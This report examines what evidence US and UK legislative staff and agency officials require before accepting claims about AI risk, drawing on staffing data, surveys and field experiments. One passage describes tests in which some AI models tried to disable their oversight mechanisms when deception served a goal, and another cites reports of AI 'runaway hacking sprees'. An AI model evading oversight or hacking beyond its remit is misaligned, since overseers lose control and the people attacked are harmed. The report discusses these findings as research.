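# What evidence legislative staff and officials require before they accept claims about AI risk

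## Who assesses AI risk claims in legislatures and agencies

Researchers, companies and campaign groups have been warning legislatures and government agencies about advanced artificial intelligence. Some warn that AI systems will help people make biological weapons or break into computer networks. Others warn of loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Many of these harms have not happened, so officials and their staff have to decide how much evidence, and what kind, they need before they accept a warning or act on it. That threshold is an evidentiary standard. Drug regulators write theirs down in detail, but in a legislature the working standard may be only an aide's sense of what her boss could defend in public.

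Most of the people who assess claims about AI risk are legislative staff, whom a legislator or committee employs to research issues, meet outside groups, draft text and advise. Many of the same claims reach agency officials, the civil servants and appointees in the executive branch who assess risks, set standards and write rules. Both groups usually hear a claim at a briefing, a meeting where an outside person explains an issue. A briefing often ends with an ask, a request for a specific action such as signing a statement, tabling a question or sponsoring a bill.

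### The offices and their staff

A member of the US House of Representatives had about 15 staff in 2023, according to a count from the chamber's telephone directory in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023). About eight worked in Washington and the rest in the home district, where much of the work is helping constituents with federal agencies. The law caps each office at 18 permanent employees and four part-time or temporary ones. A report to the Committee on House Administration (2021) suggested raising those caps to 25 and ten, but Petersen still gave the old limits in 2023. Senators have more staff, about 42 each with 25 of them in Washington, based on totals from the Senate's directories in *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* (Petersen and Wolanin, 2023).

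Staff in a personal office serve one legislator across every subject. Apart from the chief of staff, the scheduler and the press team, a House office has only a handful of people to cover all of federal policy, usually called legislative assistants. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which does research for Congress, analysed 144 job advertisements for legislative assistants and found that they assigned each person between one and nine issues. The same person also drafts bills and amendments, writes memos and floor statements, answers constituent mail and meets advocacy groups. Applicants typically needed two years or less of experience in Congress. The Congressional Research Service warns that the ads may not be typical of all congressional hiring, but the picture they give is plausible. One "issue" can be as wide as health care, and an aide who covers AI might also cover telecommunications,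 trade and veterans' affairs.

Committee staff specialise in the subjects their committee covers, so they are likely to scrutinise a thin technical claim more closely than personal office staff would. Petersen counted 1,891 House committee staff in 1977 and 1,170 in 2023, a fall of 38%, while the number of personal office staff grew slightly. In 2023 the House science committee had 44 staff and Energy and Commerce had 88. The Senate commerce and science committee had 71 in 2022. These totals include both parties and every role, from counsel to clerk, so far fewer people on any one committee follow AI closely. The job advertisements covered only personal offices, so they do not show how many subjects a committee aide handles.

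A British MP has less support than either. The Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority (IPSA), which funds MPs' offices, bases the staffing budget on five full-time people. Many MPs employ more than five, according to Nichols (2026) in *Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority*, a written answer for the parliamentary committee that oversees IPSA. Some have ten or more, IPSA said in evidence published by UK Parliament, though offices of that size tend to rely on part-time contracts. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, puts the typical MP's staff at three to five, many of them busy mainly with constituency work. She briefed these lawmakers for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for regulation of the most powerful AI systems, and found that hardly any office had someone with time to research AI. Peers, the members of the House of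 Lords, often have fewer staff and sometimes none, so a peer may be the only person in the office to brief. An official answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Peers* (2021) says that a peer may sponsor building passes for three support staff but receives no money specifically to pay them.

Agency teams vary too much in size for a typical figure to be useful. One example is the White House biosecurity team, which coordinates agencies but is not itself an agency. It had as many as 30 people by the end of Joe Biden's presidency, former officials said anonymously in *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. After Donald Trump returned to office the team shrank, and at times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity. Those who filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance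 and two CIA staffers with little expertise in the field. The White House replied that it was strengthening the policy it had inherited, but did not address the questions about staff. If the account is right, the White House had far fewer specialists to assess a technical claim about AI and pathogens after the change of administration.

Surveys suggest that congressional staff in the United States are overloaded. Goldschmidt (2024), in *State of the Congress 2024*, reported that 81% of 138 senior staff felt overwhelmed by the demands of their jobs. The *Congressional Capacity Brief*, which draws on surveys of nearly 800 staff in 2017 and 2019, describes aides as overworked and underpaid, and as short of policy experience because so many leave. Response rates were low. Only 5% of the people Goldschmidt invited completed her survey, and the Legislative Branch Capacity Working Group received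 441 replies to the 2017 questionnaire it sent to 8,485 professional staff in Washington. The busiest staff may not have replied, or the unhappiest may have been the most eager to, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the general finding of overload, which fits the headcounts.

### Who can draft, amend or block a measure

Aides cannot vote, so their influence on a measure depends on the powers of the person they work for, and those powers vary considerably.

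| Setting | Draft | Amend | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| US personal office | Aides write bills; the member introduces them | Aides write amendments; the member offers them | A representative has one vote; a senator can also slow a bill by refusing the unanimous consent that the Senate relies on to move business |
| US committee staff | They write text for the chair or for the senior member of the minority party | They prepare changes for the markup, the session in which a committee amends a bill | The chair can decline to schedule a bill, and most bills die this way |
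| MP's office | An MP can introduce a bill, but few such bills pass without government support | An MP can table (formally submit) amendments | One vote, unless enough colleagues join |
| Peer's office | A peer can introduce a bill, with similarly poor odds | A peer can table amendments | The Lords together can delay most bills by about a year |
| Agency team | Officials write rules and guidance within powers that a statute gives them | They can revise their own rules but not the statute | They can stall by not finishing a rule |

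Stalling can have large effects. The Trump administration cast doubt on a 2024 policy under which companies were to screen buyers of genetic material that could be used to make biological agents. The president told officials to produce a revised version by August 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that more than a year later, it had not appeared.

The aide with the most time for a briefing often doesn't work for a member who can move a bill. A legislative assistant to a junior representative can draft an excellent AI bill that never gets a hearing. Majority committee aides have far more influence over which text goes forward, and they answer to a chair who has her own priorities.

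### Where staff can check a claim

An aide who doubts a briefer can consult the legislature's own research bodies. Petersen describes the Congressional Research Service as nonpartisan staff whom all members and committees share. Any office can ask its analysts for a report or a private answer. The Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes for Congress and assesses new technologies. In Britain, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology produces short briefings on scientific subjects, which outside experts review before publication. The House of Commons Library and House of Lords Library publish impartial research and answer members' questions.

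In a 2016 survey cited by the Brennan Center, 81% of senior U.S. congressional aides called access to high-quality, nonpartisan expertise "very important", but only 24% were "very satisfied" with what they had. Satisfaction has apparently improved since then, as Goldschmidt found that the "very satisfied" share rose by 20 percentage points between 2022 and 2023. Her sample was small, so the size of the increase is doubtful, but its direction fits the general improvement her respondents reported in Congress's support services.

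Universities and companies also offer training. Stanford University's institute for AI, Stanford HAI, held its first congressional boot camp on AI in August 2022. Its *HAI Policy Boot Camp* (2022) describes three days of sessions for 25 staff from both parties and both chambers, covering topics such as jobs, privacy, deepfakes, health care, competition with China and foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which many AI products run. The institute calls the boot camp an annual programme, but 25 places is small compared with the roughly 8,500 professionals who work for Congress in Washington, and the first group attended three months before ChatGPT was released.

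Companies can reach officials on a larger scale. In July 2025, OpenAI hosted more than 50 government experts in San Francisco to discuss biological defence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. MPs and their aides told García Martínez that technology firms often lobby them about AI's benefits. So officials get much of what they know about AI from the companies that sell it, which have the best access to the systems and a stake in how officials see them.

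### Four kinds of claim

"AI is dangerous" can stand for several quite different assertions, and an aide would check each of them differently.

Some claims about AI risk concern harm that has already occurred, such as the Philadelphia Inquirer's 2026 report that AI systems had recently "gone on runaway hacking sprees". An aide can ask who the victim was, when the harm happened and what is in the logs. The argument is then about how serious the harm was, what caused it and whether existing law covers it.

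Other claims rest on a capability that researchers have measured in a test. In her briefings, García Martínez uses an example from the 2024 paper *Frontier models are capable of in-context scheming* by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. The researchers gave models a goal and put them in staged settings where deception would serve it. Some models tried to switch off the mechanisms meant to oversee them. Nobody was harmed, and a sceptic can accept all the results but doubt that they predict behaviour in ordinary use.

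A forecast based on a trend also relies on an assumption about the future. Experts told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the gap between the digital and biological worlds is still a major hurdle for anyone trying to turn an AI model's advice into a pathogen. The newspaper added that this could change as companies seek to automate laboratories. An aide can look into the automation effort today, but has to use judgement about whether and when it will get far enough to remove the hurdle.

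The last group of claims concerns systems that do not exist. In 2023 Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". One argument behind this concern involves superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. The argument is that developers may build such a system before they know how to give it reliable goals, and that people could not then stop it. Tests of present-day models cannot settle whether this is correct. An aide can quickly confirm that the signatures are real, but they show only what the signatories fear, and the argument's premises need separate support.

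Every claim here except the hacking report is speculative, meaning that it concerns a harm not yet observed and rests on inference from models, trends, tests or expert judgement. Calling a claim speculative does not dismiss it, since governments routinely prepare for floods and epidemics that have not happened. Claims can also combine observation with speculation. In 2025, OpenAI's researchers judged that their models were close to a "high" level of biological capability, a judgement that combined test results with a guess about the next model.

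Two further terms come up in warnings that AI will help people do harm. Uplift is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the same person without it. Marginal risk is the risk a technology adds beyond what existing tools, such as a search engine, already make possible. The choice of comparison can greatly change the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 untrained people attempt a dangerous laboratory procedure, and five succeed with a textbook, eight with a search engine and ten with an AI model. The model doubles the textbook's success rate, adding five percentage points, but adds only two points over the search engine, which everyone already has. Marginal risk also depends on how many people would try and how much damage one success would do. A model's high score on a biology exam doesn't establish any of these quantities, although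 it may be a good reason to measure them.

### Five meanings of "persuasive"

People who brief lawmakers like to report that an argument "worked". The word can refer to any of five outcomes:

1. Staff give the claim attention. They open the email, take the meeting or ask for more material.
2. Staff believe it, or at least think it more likely than they did before.
3. Staff pass it to the legislator, in a memo, a talking point or a draft question for a hearing.
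4. The legislator says so publicly, by making a speech or signing a statement.
5. A law changes, or an agency adopts a binding rule.

The outcomes often come in this order, but not always. An aide can believe a warning and never mention it because her boss isn't on the relevant committee. A legislator can sign a statement after talking with a colleague while the staff remain unconvinced. Belief is the hardest of the five to observe, since outsiders mostly have to rely on what politicians and their aides tell them, and both are polite. García Martínez says parliamentarians rarely tell a visitor that the meeting was a waste of time. She therefore looks for actions, such as an introduction to a colleague or an offer to sponsor an event. The result she stresses most is that one in three of the lawmakers her group met publicly supported its campaign.

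That is an outcome of the fourth kind, and a striking one given how strongly the campaign's statement was worded. But it is unclear how many of those lawmakers were already worried before the meeting, since there was no comparison group of similar lawmakers who had not been briefed. Changes in law and policy are even harder to credit to any one argument. The Trump administration spent 2025 removing barriers to AI development, then in spring 2026 began to embrace government oversight of unreleased models. The Philadelphia Inquirer attributes the change to a new generation of models that could hack into computer networks, and anyone who had briefed the White House on AI risk that winter would struggle to show that the briefing had made any difference.

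## What staff say they find credible and useful

Researchers have asked congressional staff for decades what they do with expert evidence. Few asked about AI, which was then a minor subject in most legislatures. They asked about scientific research in general, or about subjects such as energy, water and climate change, so the answers apply to warnings about AI only by analogy.

The Legislative Use of Research Survey was an attempt to measure in a standard way how legislative staff use and value research. *Pulling back the curtain* (Long, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial of the survey with 80 congressional staff. The questions cover how much staff use research, how much they value it, how often they deal with researchers, and how often they turn to universities compared with other sources such as the internet. In *A new measure to understand the role of science in US Congress*,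 the academic article on the survey, the team wrote that it knew of no earlier quantitative measure for national policymakers in the United States. Each group of items performed well in statistical checks. But the team was mainly testing its questions, and interviews have produced more informative numbers on what staff do with evidence.

### Research in support of existing positions

Congressional offices mostly use science to support positions they already hold. Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues (2024), in *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking*, call this strategic use, and call it substantive use when an office without a settled position consults science to form one. Between 2017 and 2019, the team interviewed 16 staff in depth, then asked structured questions of 42 House and Senate staff who worked on energy, natural resources or science. They also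 surveyed 68 fellows, people with advanced scientific degrees who spend a year working in Congress. Participants named the five issues they worked on most, said whether their office had a position on each, and described how they used science.

Congressional staff used science strategically 73% of the time and substantively 19%, according to Faunalytics' *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool*, a summary for animal advocates of a study by Akerlof and colleagues. Research on congressional committees in the 1980s had found about 17% substantive use. Akerlof and colleagues had expected fellows, who are scientists working in Congress, to make more substantive use of science because of their training. The split for fellows was almost the same, at 68% and 18%, so a lack of scientific training is probably not the main cause of the low substantive use. They point to the structure and culture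 of the institution.

At least 71% of staff used science to develop or amend legislation, whether or not their office already had a position, so offices that use science strategically don't necessarily ignore it. An aide whose boss wants an AI bill may look hard for material that improves the text. An aide whose office has no view on an issue such as loss of control faces more obstacles. When their office had no position, 94% of staff said they lacked time, compared with 67% when it had one, and they had more trouble finding information and working out whom to ask. Staff often complained about biased sources in both situations (76% and 71%), and so few people were interviewed that the five-point gap could be one or two aides.

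Close to 60% of staff also found it hard to explain science to people outside the office. This could matter a good deal for arguments about superintelligence, because an aide has to repeat them to a legislator, who may then have to repeat them to a journalist. An aide who follows an argument in a meeting but can't reconstruct it afterwards is unlikely to pass it on.

Among the fellows, 58% said that other considerations outweighed the science, while 30% named inconclusive evidence as an obstacle. This is mildly encouraging for anyone with an uncertain claim about AI. But climate and energy researchers have decades of measurements, and a claim about AI systems that don't exist yet might draw many more complaints about inconclusive evidence.

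Energy and natural resources are also among the subjects that divide Congress most sharply, which may have raised the strategic share. Offices may be more open-minded on issues where the parties haven't chosen sides. Similarly, according to an article published by SPSP, a society of social and personality psychologists, research has little influence where ideology is strong but more on new or technical issues.

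### The reputation of the source

Aides with only an afternoon to assess a technical claim can rarely check the method behind it. SPSP reports that policymakers judge research more by its source than by its methods, and look for a source known to be reliable and nonpartisan. They also care whether their opponents will accept the research, because they have to negotiate with those opponents. A study of AI risk that only one party trusts is therefore of limited use even to that party.

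For *Recommended Practices for Science Communication with Policymakers*, Suhay, Cloyd and colleagues interviewed 22 members of Congress and 20 staff from both parties, surveyed more than 600 scientists and reviewed earlier research. An expert's degrees, publications, employer and previous advisory work affect whether policymakers find her credible. In a document, staff look for citations to peer-reviewed work, a full report behind the one-page summary and the names of the funders. An aide can check all of this in a few minutes, but a paper on deceptive AI could pass every check and still rest on a weak experiment.

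Personal connections also matter. A recommendation from someone close to the legislator can secure a meeting, and offices most trust people who have been useful to them before. Suhay and colleagues combine their interviews with advice from the literature and don't say how many interviewees mentioned each signal, so their list is a reasonable guide to which signals matter but can't be used to rank them.

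In a study of water policy, Petty and colleagues sorted what congressional staff told them into themes. Trusted relationships came first with 49.6%, ahead of the interests of relevant stakeholders with 33.8%. Kirshenbaum's doctoral dissertation at Michigan State University, *Exploring the Self-Perceived Role of Senior Legislative Staffers in Decision-Making* (2024), recounts these results and then presents her own interviews, which are less flattering to experts.

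In 2022, Kirshenbaum spoke with 26 current and former senior staff who had drafted science legislation, 15 from Democratic offices and 11 from Republican ones. She asked where they would look for information on PFAS (a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals), genetically modified organisms and climate change, and most gave much the same answer for all three. She ranked the sources by how often and how favourably staff mentioned them. Party leadership came first, followed by committee staff, the internet, constituents and colleagues. Government resources such as the Congressional Research Service were sixth and industry lobbyists seventh. Academic scientists came eighth, think tanks ninth and non-governmental organisations last.

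On this ranking, a group that campaigns about AI risk starts at the bottom, the academics it cites start a little higher, and lobbyists for AI companies start slightly above both. Staff suspected non-governmental organisations of chasing funding and of answering to boards with their own aims. They liked lobbyists who knew the history of an issue and would say frankly what deal their clients could accept, though one aide warned that lobbyists could outmanoeuvre an inexperienced office. Some staff admitted feeling pressure to follow their party leadership even when they knew the party's position was scientifically wrong.

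The ranking may not hold in Britain. Committee staff at Westminster serve the whole committee rather than a party, so the second source on Kirshenbaum's list has no close equivalent there.

The longest-serving staff relied on colleagues, committee staff and lobbyists, while those with less than three years in the job were the most likely to use the internet, the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office. Job advertisements for legislative assistants ask for little experience, so the aide who handles AI in a House personal office is often in this newer group. She may read a clear Congressional Research Service report, or a page near the top of her search results, before she hears from any expert.

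Experts scored much better in a survey by a researcher named Rehr. Staff's most valued sources were the Congressional Research Service (55%), academic or issue experts (39%) and the Congressional Budget Office (32%), according to GW Today's *Credibility on Capitol Hill*. The 55% were those who rated the research service's information "very valuable", as Roll Call explained. These results may be compatible with Kirshenbaum's interviews, where academics came eighth, because Rehr's category includes "issue experts", who could work for a think tank or a trade association. An aide can also value academics highly and still not think of calling one when a question comes up. Kirshenbaum's interviewees mostly considered consulting academics whose university was in their own state.

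Staff rate the press more favorably. The Public Affairs Council's *Surround Sound* (2019) reports a poll of 173 congressional and federal staff, conducted with the polling company Morning Consult. 75% said major newspapers were beneficial to political discourse and 9% said they were harmful, compared with 77% and 3% for local newspapers. The question was about political discourse in general, and an aide who admires a newspaper may still doubt its story about AI. But staff are probably more receptive to a local news report of an AI-related fraud than to the same facts in a campaign group's leaflet.

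### Doubts about crises and models

Campaigners who call AI an emergency are addressing staff who hear the same about many other issues. Kirshenbaum found a general sense among staff that scientists and organisations present nearly every issue as a crisis. One aide in a Democratic office estimated that "95% of the time they're not telling the truth", and described the job as finding the other 5%. The number is a figure of speech, and the same aide acknowledged that much of the rhetoric was well-intentioned. Still, staff who are used to discounting such warnings are likely to discount a claim that AI could kill everyone.

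Several staff were just as wary of statistics. An aide in a Republican office complained that academics are obsessed with statistical models that don't predict much and that confuse correlation with causation. The aide meant political and social research, but the same complaint could easily be made about a chart that extends a trend in AI capabilities by three years. Others objected to experts who think data should settle a political question. One said that data on a page doesn't always help people understand the implications.

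The two parties may differ in how much they trust scientists, though the interviews are weak evidence on this. Several of Kirshenbaum's interviewees said that many Republican staff openly distrust academics, and the aide who said so most bluntly worked for Democrats. Suhay and colleagues interviewed members and staff of both parties and found that most thought highly of universities and scientific societies. The findings may differ because the two studies' interviewees were different kinds of people. Interviewees may also have been more candid about their opponents than about themselves.

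### Constituents and undecided legislators

Staff say constituents are among the strongest influences on legislators. In a survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that works with congressional offices, staff said constituents have far more influence on undecided lawmakers than lobbyists do. Constituents came up in 16 of Kirshenbaum's 26 interviews, and she ranked them fourth as a source of information on science.

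State politics looks similar. In *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, a study of how the state's legislature uses research on health, one interviewee said that high-level research loses out to questions about how a measure affects members' districts, what the political calculus of voting yes or no is, and who opposes it.

This suggests that AI warnings are less persuasive when they lack constituent relevance, a visible connection between an issue and the people or places a legislator represents. A loss-of-control scenario threatens every district equally, so no legislator has a special reason to act. A warning about cyberattacks is easier to make local because a briefer can name the hospitals in the state that an attack might shut down. But the surveys concern what sways legislators, and they don't establish that a local example makes staff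 believe a technical claim. The example may only get the claim onto the agenda.

Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, also found that the senior congressional staff they surveyed systematically misjudged opinion in their own districts and states. The error was larger among staff who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information. Kirshenbaum's interviewees admitted that they don't seek out all constituents equally, and one said that poor and vulnerable people lose out most. So when an aide says that nobody back home cares about AI, she may be accurately describing the people she hears from but not the district as a whole.

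### Respectable answers and willing respondents

American University, where Suhay works, says that every one of the project's interviewees supported science and the scientific community. Politicians and staff know that this answer sounds good, and a politician would be unlikely to tell a visiting researcher anything else. Someone can also support science and still spend most of the week looking for studies that agree with their boss. The 73% figure for strategic use is more informative because Akerlof and colleagues asked about particular issues and what staff had done on each.

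HuffPost's *Having Real Influence on Capitol Hill* reports a survey in which 41% of staff rated lobbyists valuable or very valuable for learning about policy, which put them below colleagues, the national press, constituents and web searches. Almost a third of lobbyists considered themselves very influential, nearly four times the share of staff who considered them so. Lobbyists may overstate their influence, or staff may understate it because few people in politics like to say that lobbyists influence them. The survey can't settle which explanation is right.

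More than half of Kirshenbaum's interviewees told her that lobbyists were an important source of scientific information, and one called a good lobbyist "worth their weight in gold". Kirshenbaum used to work in the Senate and recruited many interviewees through people she knew, so they may have spoken more freely to her. But her sample included staff with decades of service, who depend on lobbyists more than newcomers do. She also warns that participants may have tried to make themselves, their offices or their parties look good.

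Another problem is who agrees to take part. Through persistent emailing, Long and colleagues got replies to 50.8% of their cold emails, and 64% of those who replied agreed to complete the survey. About a third of the people they approached therefore said yes, far more than the 9% to 15% typical of earlier studies. In *Political party, ideology, and variations in research dissemination preferences*, Purtle, Dodson and Brownson got a 50.4% response rate from state legislators in a telephone survey of 862 people. Surveys of agency officials are scarcer, but *Determinants of using children's mental health research in policymaking*, a study of state officials, had a response rate of 33.7%.

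Even a survey with a good response rate can be biased, because aides who spend half an hour on a questionnaire about research probably like research more than those who delete the email. *Which staffers are worth forming relationships with to further science?* (O'Neill, Pugel and colleagues, 2024) tracked 749 federal staffers whom a university programme contacted in 2021 and 2022. Mid-level aides were three and a half times more likely to agree to a first meeting than junior staff such as interns, and Democratic aides were one and a half times more likely to agree than Republican ones. If similar staffers answer surveys, surveys of research use will tend to overstate how much Congress as a whole welcomes researchers.

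People also may not act on the intentions they report. *Opportunities to improve policy dissemination by tailoring communication materials* relies on what state legislators say they prioritise in research, and cautions that its results hold only if they act accordingly. Randomised outreach to legislative offices avoids this problem by recording what offices do.

### Surveys about AI

For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) emailed a survey about AI to 7,355 state legislators in the United States in December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT was released. In total, 129 offices in 44 states took part, a response rate of about 2%, which the researchers call typical for such surveys. The sample was close to the full population in most respects, though 65% of respondents were Republicans, compared with 54% of all state legislators. Even so, it seems likely that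 respondents were unusually interested in AI.

Respondents were already inclined to act: 96% supported careful management of AI, and 65% thought it better to start regulating now than to wait. When they had to choose between two statements, 73% agreed that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, and the rest agreed that these risks would not be too hard to address. Support was lower for specific measures, with 64% willing to back privacy legislation and 45% willing to back a requirement that companies assess the risks of certain AI products. Because nearly everyone favours being careful with AI, briefers can infer little from that agreement about whether a legislator would vote for a particular measure.

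Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on urgency and ethical risk. But the sample contained only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so only a gap of roughly 18 percentage points or more would have been statistically significant, and a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected. The gap was large enough to detect on the form regulation should take. 67% of Democrats favored formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, most of whom preferred looser oversight. Republicans were also about 31 points less likely to support building the government's own AI expertise.

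Legislators also ranked seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI. Republicans placed private companies a full standard deviation higher than Democrats did. On AI policy in general, academics and think tanks came second on average for Democrats and third for Republicans. Both parties put them second on ethical and social questions and third on security and economic competition. Academics did far better here than in Kirshenbaum's interviews, but legislators were again judging whom they ought to listen to, and an aide in a hurry may consult someone else.

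Legislators answered questions about their knowledge of AI, its benefits and risks, possible regulations and whom to consult, but they were not asked what evidence of a catastrophic risk would convince them. Kirshenbaum studied other subjects, as did Akerlof and colleagues. Any claim about what a legislator would want to see before accepting that AI could help someone start a pandemic is therefore an inference from how staff treat evidence on chemicals, climate and privacy.

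HillFaith, a Christian ministry to congressional staff, surveyed congressional aides more recently. According to BriefGlance's *Congressional Aides Prefer Hybrid AI Regulation Over Federal Preemption*, 57% of aides wanted federal and state governments to share authority over AI, and aides in both parties worried about opaque algorithms and bias. BriefGlance gives no sample size, response rate or question wording, so this survey is harder to assess, and the percentage is best treated as unconfirmed.

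Jacobson and colleagues also studied how legislators acted on AI bills, which partly makes up for the limits of the survey. In 2021 Colorado's legislature passed a bill on AI in insurance pricing on a party-line vote, with no academic witnesses. A year later six academics testified in favour of a bill to restrict facial recognition, and it won some Republican support. Academic testimony may have helped, but lighter opposition could also account for much of the difference. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents had opposed the first bill or asked for radical changes, while only two witnesses testified against the second.

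A 2019 Idaho bill set rules for software that estimates how risky it is to release a defendant before trial. Its supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased. Mark Manweiler, speaking for the state's criminal defence lawyers, called this "a theoretical potential problem" and said that the existing bail system was already treating poor defendants unfairly. Other opponents denied that the bias existed. The sponsor, Representative Chaney, then argued instead that nobody outside the companies could see how much weight the software gave to each factor, and that the public should at least be able to inspect it. He dropped the requirement to show that the tools were free from bias but kept the one for public access, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously.

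Jacobson and colleagues attribute the change mainly to party politics, since the parties are divided over race but not over transparency, and this probably explains most of it. The new argument also had the advantage that a doubtful legislator could check it. People could dispute whether the software would discriminate, but anyone could confirm that the companies were keeping its workings secret.

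## What legislative offices respond to in field experiments

In a field experiment, researchers randomly assign people or organisations, such as legislative offices, to different treatments during their normal work and record their behaviour. Because assignment is random, a large difference between the groups afterwards is probably due to the treatment. Researchers have used this method to test emails about AI policy, briefings on pending bills and a programme that pairs congressional offices with academics.

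### Emails about AI policy

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. The emails offered information about AI and invited legislators to a webinar that December. Each office received one of six versions. The control message gave only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Other offices got neutral facts with a fact sheet, or a narrative such as the story of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The framing also varied, with some messages stressing ethics and society and others stressing economic and technological competition.

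An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on the fact sheet or story, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Relative to the control message, expert information raised engagement by 28% and narratives raised it by 34%. The study's abstract doesn't give the control group's rate, so these percentages alone don't show how many more offices engaged. The gains would be about 1.4 and 1.7 percentage points if 5% of control offices engaged, or 5.6 and 6.8 points if 20% did. A low rate is plausible because few state legislators answered the AI survey that the same two researchers helped run that December, though clicking a link takes far less effort than answering a questionnaire.

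Schiff and Schiff conclude that narratives are just as effective as expert information. If each approach went to about 2,400 offices and the control rate was 5%, narratives would have drawn attention from only about seven more offices than expert information. With a control rate of 20%, the difference would be about 29 offices. Chance could easily produce either gap or hide a moderate advantage for one approach. The safer conclusion is that both drew more attention than a message about the think tank itself.

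Ethical and economic frames did equally well, and Schiff and Schiff say this held regardless of party. Offices engaged more in states with well-resourced legislatures and in states that had not yet legislated on AI. Those characteristics were not randomised, so they may not have caused the difference, though a legislature with full-time staff is more likely to have someone who opens an email about an unfamiliar subject.

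A click shows that someone in the office, perhaps an intern, was curious, but not that anyone believed the message or told the legislator about it. None of the messages were about catastrophic risk, and all went out before ChatGPT, when an email about AI was more of a novelty.

### Briefings on pending bills

A trial of in-person briefings measured something much closer to a political decision. In his doctoral dissertation, *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) describes briefing legislators in an unnamed southern state on behalf of a veterans caucus, a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs. He worked for the caucus as an unpaid intern, with the approval of the Speaker's office.

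In 2015 Zelizer prepared material on 16 real bills and approached 76 of the 99 members of the state's lower house. He picked four of the bills at random for each legislator. In meetings of about 15 minutes, he handed out a short report on each bill's purpose, its cost and how it would change the law. One bill would have exempted military training courses from the limit on how many courses a student could take before a state scholarship stopped paying. Because those courses counted towards the limit, trainee officers could lose up to two semesters of funding. Zelizer told legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills, and he didn't discuss what other politicians or interest groups wanted.

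All 76 agreed to meet. The main outcome was cosponsorship, in which a legislator publicly adds her name to a colleague's bill. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills on which Zelizer briefed them and 8.1% of the others, a difference of 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 9.6). The briefings probably increased cosponsorship, but the true effect could be anything from a very slight increase to more than a doubling.

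In the Niskanen Center podcast episode *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), Zelizer said he had to talk to 20 legislators to convince one to cosponsor a bill. That figure applies to a campaigner who cares about a single bill. Each of Zelizer's meetings covered four bills, so he gained roughly one extra cosponsorship for every five meetings. Cosponsored bills still often fail, as the scholarship bill did, apparently because it would have cost the state at least $200,000 a year.

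There is some evidence that the briefings did more than alert legislators to bills they would otherwise have missed. Zelizer looked separately at bills that reached the floor, which legislators would have heard about anyway. The effect was 5.8 points for those bills and 5.2 points for the others. This evidence is weak because only six bills reached the floor.

Votes on one badly drafted bill also suggest that legislators took in the content. The bill contained an error serious enough to provoke powerful lobbyists, and Zelizer's briefing described the error. The sponsor later corrected it, and 93% of the legislators who had not heard about the bill from Zelizer voted for it. Support was about 17 points lower among those who had. Zelizer warns against making too much of one bill that he singled out afterwards, but goodwill from the briefing would not explain the lower support.

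The briefings had little effect on legislators who rarely cosponsored the bill sponsor's other bills, and much more on those who often did. This fits with congressional staff telling Akerlof and colleagues that they mostly use science to support positions their office already holds. The pattern is less certain than the average effect because Zelizer could not randomise how like-minded two legislators were.

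Group discussion had a different effect in another of Zelizer's experiments, in which a bipartisan caucus of first-term members discussed randomly selected bills at its meetings. Cosponsorship and voting support both rose, most of all among legislators from the party opposite the sponsor's. Zelizer isn't sure why, but legislators may be more suspicious of a bill from the other party until they have talked it through with colleagues. If so, someone with a warning about AI might do better to get members of both parties talking than to see each of them alone.

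Information also passed between colleagues. Legislators in this state shared offices, and in 2016 Zelizer repeated the briefings to see whether they affected officemates he had not briefed. In his dissertation he estimated this indirect effect at nearly 80% of the direct one, but in the 2022 interview he put it at about 60%. Christian Fong, a political scientist featured on the same podcast, studied members of Congress who joined a committee partway through a session. After a member joined, colleagues who usually cosponsored that member's bills voted with the member about four more times per session. Fong's study was not an experiment, but it suggests that convincing one committee member may also influence colleagues who trust her.

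Veterans' bills were an easy subject for Zelizer's experiment. They were popular, only one drew any "no" votes on the floor, and none of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans. The legislature had also abolished its joint veterans committee a few years earlier, after which the median House member's cosponsorship of veterans' bills fell from 12.5% to 4.7%. Zelizer was probably providing information that legislators weren't getting elsewhere. Legislators may know just as little about AI, but technology companies already lobby them on it, and a briefer who warns of danger can expect someone to disagree afterwards. Zelizer expects legislators to take far fewer cues from one another on prominent, contested issues, where they are better informed.

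### Academics working with congressional offices

The third trial took place in Congress and concerned policy on children and families. In *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (2021), Crowley, Scott and colleagues tested the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a programme that connects researchers with congressional offices. In 2019 they randomised 96 offices into two equal groups. Programme staff asked aides in the intervention group what they were working on and what evidence they needed. They then matched each office with a team of researchers and arranged meetings, in the hope that these would lead to further requests. The control offices were offered only publicly available research-based resources.

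The trial also randomly assigned 226 researchers to either the full programme or a standard policy training course. Engagement with policymakers fell significantly among those who took the standard course, but not among those in the programme.

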